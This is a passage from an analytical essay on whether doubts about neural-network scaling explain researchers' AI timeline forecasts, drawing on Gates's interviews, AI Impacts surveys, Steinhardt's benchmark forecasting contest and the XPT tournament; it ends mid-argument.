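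This looks like the pattern one would expect if doubts about scaling produced late forecasts, given how few NLP researchers accepted the scaling statement in the metasurvey. But the group is very small. In the simplified version, 19 of the 93 people with a classifiable answer expected general AI within 50 years, and 74 did not. If field made no difference, the chance that a group of *n* people would contain nobody with a short horizon would be about

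(74/93)ⁿ

This chance is 10% for ten people, 6% for twelve and 5% for thirteen. It falls clearly below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only at fourteen. The formula treats each answer as an independent draw. An exact count of the ways to pick a group from these 93 people gives slightly lower figures, 5.3% for twelve and 4.0% for thirteen. Either way the result is borderline. Finding none among twelve is also compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to 22%, slightly more than the 20% in the whole sample.

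The rate in the whole sample may be a little high. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates says that the five recommended researchers, who were generally more senior, had thought unusually hard about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In the extreme case where all five expected general AI within 50 years and none of them worked on language, the rate among everyone else would be 14 in 88, or 16%. The chance of finding nobody with that expectation in a group of twelve would then be about 13%. The result therefore depends heavily on a few people.

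NLP was not the only field with nobody in the under-50 category. When researchers were classified by profile, the same was true of optimisation, the study of the mathematical procedures used to train models. When they were classified by interview answers, it was true of near-term AI safety and of interpretability, which studies what goes on inside models. Shermohammed compared about a dozen fields under each method, most of them small. Applying the formula to the approximate size of each field suggests that chance alone would leave about one field with nobody in that category under either method. The actual numbers, including NLP, were two and three respectively. What NLP researchers had said elsewhere was a reason to look at their field in particular, but a reader who noticed the result first and thought of the reason afterwards should not put much weight on the result.

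The simplified categories may also undercount short horizons. Four people mentioned a date within 50 years but also gave a wide range, so they are counted only under "wide range". Some of them may have worked on language.

The interviews don't clearly show that language researchers were more likely to say general AI would never arrive, as one might expect if they were unusually sceptical about neural networks. Under the classification by profile, the field most strongly associated with this doubt was computer vision, where AlexNet had shown what large neural networks could do. The correlation between working in vision and saying that general AI would arrive was −0.33. For NLP, the correlation was too weak to reach the 5% level. The vision result is also shaky, since it does not reach that level under the classification by interview answers, and the team warned against calling any one of so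 many correlations significant.

Other traits were about as closely related to the answers as field was. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to think general AI would happen (a correlation of magnitude 0.27). Those with shorter horizons tended to have a higher h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's papers, though Gates calls this effect weak. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates describes the subfield data as "way more chaotic than any other section" and does not trust most of them.

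Even a solid difference between fields would be only indirect evidence about scaling scepticism, because working on language is a poor indicator of it. About half of the NLP researchers in the metasurvey thought a text-only model could understand language in some sense. If Gates's twelve NLP researchers were similarly divided, about six would have held this more optimistic view, and none of those six gave a horizon under 50 years. Six people are too few to prove anything, since a group that size would contain no short horizons by chance a quarter of the time. But if the absence of short horizons in NLP is real, it may come from something both groups share, such as daily contact with the mistakes of language systems.

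### One researcher's reasons

The transcripts show in more detail how an individual's beliefs relate to their forecast dates. *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* records a conversation with a computational neuroscientist, who studies the brain with mathematical models. The researcher clearly expresses scepticism about scaling, but an analysis that used NLP as the marker of scepticism would not count them as a sceptic.

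When asked whether and when general AI would come, the researcher first discussed the methods. AI capabilities were growing exponentially, the researcher said, but "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential". A saturating function rises steeply and then levels off, so rapid early growth doesn't show where it will level off. The researcher thought current technologies and approaches were very unlikely to lead to general AI, and expected that many huge technological improvements would have to come first. The researcher gave a date only after Gates repeated the question, saying that it was too far off to estimate well, but "50 plus years".

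Gates then asked directly whether the idea of reaching general AI by scaling alone was misguided. The researcher replied that each advance takes a great deal of work and many separate steps, and that any one of those steps could fail and set a fundamental ceiling on current technologies. Three things seemed to be missing:

- Hardware whose circuits behave like neurons, which could train a system continuously and with much less energy.
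- Systems that act in the world and learn while they perceive it.
- An understanding of what neural networks actually learn. The researcher was troubled that small, deliberate changes to an image could make a network give very strange answers, although people would see nothing odd.

Here a theoretical belief does lead to a late forecast. The researcher reasoned that current methods have a ceiling, so general AI needs several inventions, and since nobody knows when those will come, it must be far away. This argument led the researcher to rule out an early date, but it didn't give a specific later one. When Gates asked whether "50 plus" meant a hundred years or a thousand, the researcher didn't know.

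The number 50 may not have come from the theory either. Five minutes before the answer, Gates had asked the researcher to imagine the world at least 50 years ahead, a question that almost all the interviewees answered. People who are unsure of a quantity often settle near a number they have just heard, an effect called anchoring. We can't tell from one transcript whether that happened here. If anchoring was common in the interviews, though, it would have affected the boundary on which the NLP result depends, because an uncertain researcher who repeated "50 or more" would fall just outside the shortest category.

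The researcher also had some reservations about this belief. Gates said that scaling at OpenAI and DeepMind had produced results Gates wouldn't have expected. The researcher agreed that the results were extremely impressive, thought further surprises were possible, and said it remained to be seen whether more computing power would fix the remaining problems. The researcher said that scaling was not the kind of work they wanted to do, "which is maybe biasing my response". If so, this preference could have produced both the scepticism and the distant date, without either causing the other.

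The most common reason for answering "never", that the interviewee couldn't see general AI coming from current progress, is also ambiguous. These interviewees may believe that current methods have a ceiling, or they may not know how far the methods have advanced. The team found that some interviewees were unaware of what current systems could do.

### From conversations to categories

Turning the interviews into numbers required judgement, and the team acknowledged that the process was rough. An answer such as "50 plus years", for example, could reasonably be tagged as 50 to 200 years, more than 200 years, or a wide range. One person did most of the tagging, and Gates helped and occasionally made corrections, but nobody checked all the labels systematically. The tagging was also not blind, so the taggers could know who had given an answer and what else that person had said.

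Gates also varied the questions, adding some partway through the project and skipping others when an interviewee seemed uninterested. This affects the timing question less than most, since 96 of the 97 people gave some response to it. But its wording varied, and Gates deliberately described general AI loosely, so two researchers who gave the same date may have had different systems in mind.

The interview format may have pushed the dates later. Without the wide-range answers, the median answer in the simplified version falls in the 50-to-200-year range. But both aggregate forecasts in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which drew its respondents from the same two conferences, were under 50 years, for machines that met at least as demanding a standard. Some of the gap may come from who took part and from the many interviewees who said "never". However, the survey's respondents gave specific probabilities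 and years, whereas Gates's interviewees could answer a hard question by saying it was a long way off.

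## Milestone dates from surveys of machine-learning researchers since 2016

The 2022 AI Impacts survey is one round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the longest record of how researchers' predicted dates have changed. AI Impacts has run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and has changed few of the questions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version in 2025.

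Neither version reports a direct question about whether scaling would produce reasoning or understanding. One question about the causes of past progress comes fairly close, and it may be possible to compare the answers with the dates the same people gave.

### How three answers become one curve

A random half of respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities wording). The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years wording).

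AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points. It uses the gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for waiting times, which has a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. The fitted probability that person *i* gives to HLMI arriving within *t* years is

Fᵢ(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) · ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The aggregate curve is the average of the individual curves, year by year:

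F̄(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t)

The "50% date" is the year in which F̄ reaches one half, and it may be a year that no respondent named. For example, if a respondent gives probabilities of 5%, 15% and 35% within 10, 20 and 40 years, her 50% date comes from extending the fitted curve beyond 40 years.

This averaging method limits how much firm sceptics can delay the aggregate date. A person who thinks HLMI will never arrive contributes zero probability in every year, so if a share *s* of respondents think so, the rest must reach an average of 0.5/(1 − s) before the aggregate reaches 50%. The 2023 curve reached 10% after about 4 years and 50% after 24. If nine tenths of a group had a curve of that shape and one tenth said "never", the combined 50% date would be about 28 years away instead of 24. If a fifth said "never", it would be about 34 years away. Replacing "never" with "in a thousand years" would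 change these figures very little.

Other ways of combining the answers give somewhat different dates. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report a similar survey from 2019 and build the group curve from the median *k* and the median *θ*. This method is less sensitive to outliers, and they cite evidence that it produces more accurate forecasts. Applying it to the 2016 answers moves the 50% date for HLMI from 2061 to 2058. They also point out that a gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, which misrepresents anyone who thinks HLMI may never come. The choice of method is still open, and AI Impacts (2024) published a separate report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyse such forecasts.

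### From 2061 to 2042

The table gives the aggregate 50% dates from the four rounds. The last column is for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Round | HLMI | Years ahead | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

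The figures for December 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results that AI Impacts published in September 2026. For the 2022 round, the report gives the original figure of 2059, which Grace and colleagues later changed to 2060 after small corrections to their code and data cleaning.

The HLMI date hardly moved for six years, although GPT-2 and GPT-3 both appeared in that time. It then moved thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but this probably did not cause the change, since Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the whole sample.

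A group whose dates rested on a theory that language models would stall might behave like this, ignoring several years of gradual improvement and then revising its dates when the evidence became hard to dismiss. A group with no theory might do the same if it paid little attention to language models until they were widely discussed. The aggregate dates are consistent with both explanations.

The most recent dates may still be later than those of the field as a whole. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 authors, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples. Those companies have also invested most heavily in scaling. The results were more than 18 months old when they appeared.

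### The people who answered twice

The 2019 survey contains the only published comparison of the same researchers' HLMI forecasts at two times. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, received 84 replies, and could match 49 of them to usable earlier answers. They gave these people the original definition of HLMI and the same style of question so that the answers would be comparable.

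The panel's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076 in just over three years, so the expected wait for HLMI grew from about 46 years to about 57. With only 49 people, the change was not statistically significant. But the result does not support the idea that these researchers were steadily shortening their timelines as language models improved.

New respondents in 2019 gave a date of 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for the whole 2016 sample. But the 2019 question set an easier target, machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, so the date should have been earlier. Either researchers had become more pessimistic since 2016, or they answered with a general sense of when "human-level AI" might arrive and paid little attention to the definition.

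Forecasts for particular tasks changed even though the date for HLMI did not. Respondents in 2019 gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, whereas Zhang and colleagues report a date of 2059 from the 2016 survey. They suggest that the change may reflect the arrival of transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. A researcher's opinion of language models may therefore affect one kind of forecast and not the other, which makes it harder to infer theoretical beliefs from HLMI dates.

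### Tasks that came early and tasks that came late

Nobody can check the HLMI forecasts yet, but AI Impacts also asks about narrower tasks, 39 of them in 2023. Respondents estimate when each will be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. Grace and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 survey, whether or not they thought machines could already do it, and they do not say in their paper which tasks have been achieved.

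A reasonable rule is therefore to count a task as done once somebody has publicly shown a system doing what the question describes, at the level it specifies. This rule errs towards late dates, because a laboratory may be able to do a task long before it tries.

By this rule, AI reached the milestone of writing a good essay for a high-school history class about three years before the 2016 survey's aggregate forecast of 2026. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in United States history, a test with essays that American high-school students take for university credit. Outside graders hired by OpenAI marked the written answers. The survey also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors, which the exam did not test.

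AI reached one reasoning milestone much further ahead of its forecast date. In 2016 the aggregate date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, was about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, well above the best human score. The model did not work under exam conditions and used a great deal of computing power, but the 2016 date was still roughly 25 years too late. By 2023 researchers had already moved their forecast to less than ten years away.

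The 2016 forecast for folding laundry, by contrast, was too early. In aggregate, respondents expected a robot to do it as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022. No robot had done so by then, and respondents in 2023 still placed it in the future.

Three tasks can't establish a pattern, and a well-calibrated forecaster who gives tasks an even chance of arriving by certain dates should see about half of them arrive late. The direction of the errors is still informative. If general caution had made the forecasts slow, the laundry date should have been too late as well. Instead, researchers were too optimistic about robots' manual dexterity and too pessimistic about language and mathematics. People who underrated what large neural networks could learn from text would make roughly these errors, but so would people who had not seen the networks that learned these skills, none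 of which existed in 2016.

Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare across the surveys, 15 had later predicted dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Part of this shift, which seems to contradict the evidence of fast progress, is an artefact of the method. Respondents give a number of years from the present, so the 50% date can never fall before the survey. A task that the 2016 group expected by 2021 must therefore appear delayed in the 2023 survey, even if a machine had done it on schedule. This problem affects the comparison between 2022 and 2023 much less. Between those surveys, 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, and the average change across all 32 was one year earlier.

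The longest forecasts from 2023 concern reasoning. Grace and colleagues report 19 years (2042) until AI can write a high-quality machine-learning paper, 22 years (2045) until it can prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and 27 years (2050) until it can solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. If AI reaches any of these milestones in the 2020s, the forecast will have been wrong by more than a decade. Researchers expected machines to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house sooner, in 17 years.

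### How far wording and background move the dates

A theory of scaling would have to explain differences between forecasters that stand out against some very large differences with other causes.

The largest gap comes from asking about jobs instead of tasks. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job made up of those tasks, yet the gap was 69 years in 2023 and more than 60 in each earlier round, and Portfolio gives 56 years for December 2024. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through examples may have made full automation seem harder.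 Some respondents may also have pictured employers replacing their staff, although the question was only about feasibility.

Whether the survey fixed the years or the probabilities had a smaller but consistent effect. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and named the years put HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and assigned probabilities put it 34 years away. The fixed-years wording also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Respondents were assigned a wording at random, so their theoretical beliefs can't account for the difference. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording produces better forecasts, and weight the two equally.

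Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that in the 2016 survey, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years, and those with undergraduate degrees from North America in about 74. In 2023, respondents educated in Asia still gave a date 11 years earlier than everyone else. The 2019 survey found timelines 49% shorter for researchers educated in Asia than for those educated in North America. However, when Zhang and colleagues analysed question wording and personal characteristics together, only the wording was a significant predictor.

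Unlike question wording, region may be partly related to theory. In the metasurvey, American language researchers were much more likely than Europeans to think that a text-only model could understand language, so researchers trained in different places may have learned different views about what neural networks can do. None of the surveys in this series measured those views directly, so we can't tell how much of the regional gap comes from theory.

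Respondents seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they thought their views on when HLMI would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% said "a lot", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% said "not much", although individual forecasts varied very widely.

### A possible stand-in for scaling scepticism

The 2023 survey's closest question to one about scaling covers five inputs to AI progress: researchers' effort, the falling cost of computing, work on larger training datasets, funding, and better algorithms. Respondents estimated how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if only half as much of each had been available. For computing, they imagined that costs had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale, so that a hundredfold fall, for example, would become a tenfold fall.

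On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. The differences between the five factors were modest, and Grace and colleagues read the results as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of AI progress. They also saw far more answers of 0% and 100% (meaning that AI would have made no progress at all) than they expected, and suspect that many people misunderstood the question.

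Picking out the researchers who credit computing and data least would miss some scaling sceptics, because the question is about past progress. A researcher who thinks algorithms produced most of the last decade's gains will probably expect less from making the same systems bigger. But a researcher who gives computing the highest rating could also be a sceptic, if she believes that scaling caused the progress and is about to run out. Another could give the same rating and expect HLMI in ten years, because she sees no reason for chips to stop getting cheaper.

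The other survey questions that might measure theoretical beliefs are worse. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that some AI systems in 2043 would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics, and 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely. People who doubted it may well have doubted that language models could understand language. But the question is itself a capability forecast, so using it to explain other forecasts would be circular. Other questions asked how far the respondent's own area had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Projecting those answers forward gives a median of 19 years to human level, close to the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about high-level machine intelligence. This suggests that many researchers' dates resemble a simple extrapolation of the progress they have seen, though it doesn't show what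 they think caused that progress.

### Comparing the answers person by person

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the answers about inputs with the HLMI dates. Grace and colleagues report the two separately, and they break down the dates by respondents' background but not by what respondents thought had driven progress. In December 2024 AI Impacts published Ben Weinstein-Raun's re-analysis of the 2023 survey and its code, but the comparison also needs data linking each respondent's answers to both questions.

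Random assignment would also reduce the sample, because most respondents saw only some of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people, about 62% of respondents, answered the HLMI question, and several other optional parts of the survey drew about 650 answers each. If the inputs question drew a similar number, and the survey assigned it independently of the HLMI question, about 400 people would have answered both, enough to detect a correlation beyond about ±0.10. If the random assignment kept the two questions apart, no one would have answered both, and the answers could not be compared.

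With the individual answers, an analyst could read each person's 50% date from their fitted curve and take the logarithm of the number of years, as Zhang and colleagues did, so that one answer of a thousand years would not dominate the results. She could then test whether people who credited computing least gave later dates, comparing only people who had received the same wording and controlling for where they had studied. Because so many people gave extreme answers to the inputs question, she would repeat the test without the answers of 0% and 100%.

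To find the effect on the group's forecast, she would calculate one aggregate curve for everyone and another without the people who gave computing the least credit, then compare the 50% dates. If leaving them out moved the date by two years, this kind of scepticism would matter much less than the wording of the question.

Machines have since done some of the narrower tasks, so forecasts for those tasks can be checked against actual dates, which isn't yet possible for HLMI. Each respondent dated four of the 39 tasks, so there were only about 250 answers per task, and perhaps 60 of those would come from people who had also answered the inputs question. That is too few to analyse one task at a time. But an analyst could measure how much earlier or later each person's date was than the average for the same task, and combine these differences across tasks. If 650 people answered the inputs question,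 this would give more than 2,000 dated forecasts. Those for tasks already done would show whether the people who credited computing most came closer to the actual dates.

A weak result could mean either that beliefs about scaling had little to do with the dates researchers forecast, or that a confusing question about the past decade was a poor measure of those beliefs. A strong result would be more informative, because misunderstanding the question would tend to hide a real connection and is unlikely to create a false one.

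## Benchmark forecasting contests of 2021 and 2022

Nearly all the people in the surveys and interviews worked on AI, and many had a professional opinion about what neural networks could do. Two forecasting contests from the same period, the one Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, drew largely on people who did not work on AI. In both, participants forecast scores or dates that the organisers could later check. If people with no position in the dispute over scaling also forecast too little progress, then people can make that mistake without doubting scaling.

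### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group asked forecasters on Hypermind to predict the best score that any AI system would have reached on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH and MMLU tested mainly language models. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. The other two tested computer vision. Something Something v2 measures how well a system recognises actions in short videos, and the adversarial version of CIFAR-10 measures how well it classifies images altered to fool it.

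Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, puts the number of participants at 60 to 70 and the prize pool at $5,000 for each test. Participants gave a probability distribution over possible scores, not just one number. Platforms like Hypermind typically pay by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting what she really believes. A simple example is the quadratic rule. If she thinks an event has probability *p* and she reports *q*, her expected penalty is

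p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p. Exaggerating to make a point therefore costs her money.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in points | Result within the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high | Yes |

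The forecasts were far too low for mathematics and general knowledge, nearly right for video, and slightly too high for resistance to tampering, so the forecasters were not pessimistic about AI in general.

The forecasters were not very pessimistic about MATH either. The record stood at 6.9% when they made their forecasts, and they expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. That was a more than sevenfold rise in four years, with nearly half of it in the last year, but the record rose almost to 52% in the first year. They expected this rise even though the researchers who built MATH, including Steinhardt, had published a warning that scores were rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just more scale. The forecasters would not have predicted 52% if they had taken this to mean that language models would stall at mathematics.

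The size of the miss on MATH also depended on chance, because Google released Minerva's score of 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. Had they come due a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high. The miss on MMLU did not depend on timing in this way, because the record of 67.5% dated from March.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had simply done a bad job, since the average participant could expect to earn about $80 per test and the Hypermind interface limited how wide a distribution anyone could enter. He still concluded that the progress was surprising, because better-equipped forecasters had also underestimated it. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Its members could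 draw any distribution they liked. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher than the one Minerva reached in 2022.

Eli Lifland, a contestant who published his forecasts, expected slower progress than the crowd. In the discussion below Steinhardt's post, he called his MATH forecast "quite poor" and thought it 90% likely that the result would have fallen above his 95th percentile even with a better interface. He is one of the few participants whose wider views are on record. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, he explains that intuitions about data and environment bottlenecks had led him to move his date for advanced AI later, and that the MATH result was one of the reasons he then moved it earlier, to about 2050. Expecting such bottlenecks is related to scaling scepticism and may explain why he forecast lower than the crowd, but it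 does not explain why the crowd was 37.6 points too low.

### The second year

By 30 June 2023, the highest scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The Hypermind forecasters had raised their MATH forecast for that date from 21% to about 64%, which was only five or six points too low. In July 2022, the median MATH forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, was about 74%, four points too high.

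On MMLU the Hypermind forecasters hardly moved. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, and a simple calculation shows why Steinhardt publicly called this too low. The record holder was Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, but Minerva did much better than Chinchilla on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, averaging 75% against 54.9%. Using the better model for each group of subjects would raise the overall score by

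(75 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

to 74.2%. The crowd's forecast for a year later was lower than the score that somebody could have assembled from two existing models. Steinhardt then added the trend. Scores on MMLU had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, which would give another 14 points in a year, or about 11 if progress slowed by a quarter. Those assumptions lead to 89% and 85%, and the result fell between them.

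If a general belief that language models would stall had caused the first year's errors, Minerva should have weakened that belief for both tests, since both depended on the same kind of model. But the forecasters corrected their forecasts only for the test they had just got badly wrong, and stayed close to the latest record on the other. This looks more like adjusting from each test's last published score than applying a theory. It could also mean that they trusted language models with contest mathematics but not with law or medicine, though that would have been an odd view in 2022.

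Extrapolating a trend is not always the better method. MATH scores had jumped by an average of 2.9 points a month, and another year at that pace would have brought them to 85%, fifteen points too high. Steinhardt guessed that progress would continue at about 60% of that pace, which gives 71%.

He made his own forecasts in July 2022 after an hour's discussion with his research group, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* also examines whether his reasoning had been right. He had expected general scaling to produce most of the gain on MMLU, and he thought it had. For MATH, he guessed that larger and better-trained models with more data contributed about 11 points, and that training a model on its own correct worked solutions contributed another 8. His case is consistent with the idea that people who expect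 scaling to work forecast better. But MATH had surprised him a year earlier, and in between he had gained the news about Minerva and some practice at forecasting, which could also explain his improvement.

### Whether machine-learning researchers did worse

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, repeat a claim about this contest, that machine-learning experts underpredicted progress by even more than the forecasters did. This would matter a great deal if it were well supported, because something the experts believed might have led them to underpredict more than outsiders.

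Steinhardt did write that the median machine-learning researcher had "probably" been even more wrong, but he had no researchers' forecasts to compare. His argument has two steps:

- He had himself been surprised in 2021 by how fast the crowd expected MATH scores to rise, so his own expectation must have been lower than theirs.
- He believed that he expected faster progress than the median researcher. He would have said "somewhat" faster, and some of his students said "much" faster.

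Steinhardt recalled that when his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He acknowledged that nobody had registered predictions that could confirm his view, and he invited researchers to defend themselves by registering some.

The tournament's AI experts later did better than its generalists, contrary to Steinhardt's earlier impression. Sarma and colleagues describe this as an improvement in machine-learning researchers' calibration by the second year. The evidence does not show an improvement, because there were no first-year forecasts from researchers to compare with, and the tournament's experts were not the colleagues Steinhardt had in mind in 2022. Sarma and colleagues also call the Hypermind participants superforecasters, as Steinhardt sometimes does, although anybody could sign up.

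Suppose Steinhardt was right that the median researcher was more doubtful than the crowd. The crowd expected MATH scores to rise by only 5.8 points in the first year, so a researcher who expected no progress would have forecast 6.9% and missed by 43.4 points, compared with the crowd's 37.6. The researchers' extra doubt could then account for at most 13% of their error on that question, and they would have shared the rest with the crowd. Forecasts could differ more at longer horizons, since the crowd expected a rise of 45 points by 2025 and a confirmed sceptic might have expected almost none.

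### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 to find out whether people who disagreed about long-term threats to humanity could persuade one another. The institute reports that 169 people took part. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute's staff, divides the participants into 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her table of forecasts about AI risk lists 88 superforecasters. The two figures are almost certainly swapped, so the tournament probably had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts typically came from academic departments, research laboratories and think tanks, and AI was only one of their subjects.

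According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first submitted forecasts on their own. The organisers then grouped superforecasters and experts into separate online teams. After a round of discussion, each team of superforecasters merged with a team of experts, and the members debated again and resubmitted their forecasts. Each team also wrote a rationale summarising its members' main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones.

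The organisers could score near-term forecasts against the results. For years after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and earned more the closer those predictions were. The idea is that people who judge others' views well may also judge the world well. Hadshar points out that the method is new and that nobody yet knows how well it tracks accuracy over decades.

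The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
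| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This fits the broader finding in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* that AI experts generally expected AI to reach capability benchmarks somewhat sooner than other participants did.

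The superforecasters are a useful comparison group because they had a record of accurate forecasting and money at stake, and most had no career invested in either side of an argument about neural networks. They still underpredicted AI progress by more than the specialists did. People can therefore underpredict progress without doubting scaling on theoretical grounds, though such doubts may still have led some forecasters to expect slower progress.

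Some of the superforecasters may have been sceptical about scaling, even though they had no professional stake. Their median date for an advanced AI system, one that could pass a demanding two-hour Turing test and do well on several other tests, was 2060, compared with 2046 for the AI experts. The institute did not ask the superforecasters directly whether they thought scaling would work.

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Open Philanthropy's (2023) review of those forecasts mentions an earlier analysis that found a weak and inconclusive tendency to expect progress too soon.

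### Accuracy outside AI

The tournament also covered subjects unrelated to scaling, which help to show what kind of mistake the participants were making. Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the gap between the best and worst groups of participants at 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

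Both groups were too optimistic about clean-energy technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both technologies, as they had on AI, but their forecasts were the more accurate ones only on AI.

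This makes it harder to credit the AI experts with a better theory. They may have understood language models better, or experts may generally expect more from the technologies they study, and AI happened to be the field where that expectation was more accurate. Two fields are too few to decide between these explanations. The energy results do rule out that the participants underestimated AI progress because they underestimate technological progress in general.

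The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

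The success of a rule that extends the trend, which contains no beliefs about what neural networks can learn, does not show that people's beliefs made their forecasts worse. According to the institute, many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. The comparison also pools all 38 questions, most of which had nothing to do with language models. The trend on MATH was nearly flat in mid-2021, so extending it would have underestimated Minerva's score as badly as people did.

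The institute also found that people who forecast the near future accurately did not hold distinctive views about the distant future. Correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. When the institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy, no group stood out as more or less worried.

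This result is weaker evidence about the role of scaling beliefs than it seems. The accuracy score combines AI with energy, weapons and other subjects, so a participant who foresaw the progress on MATH but misjudged the price of hydrogen could come out as average. Beliefs about extinction risk are also distinct from beliefs about scaling, since someone may expect rapid progress and think it safe. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a person's general outlook on AI will predict her accuracy on short-term questions.

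### Whether the generalists borrowed the experts' doubt

Defenders of the sceptical explanation can reasonably reply that generalists know little about neural networks, so they read what specialists write. If specialists doubted that scaling would work, their doubt may have influenced the generalists' forecasts, in which case the generalists are not an independent comparison group.

The reply works only under a certain condition. Suppose a generalist would forecast *g* on her own, believes that specialists expect *e*, and gives the specialists a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Her forecast is then

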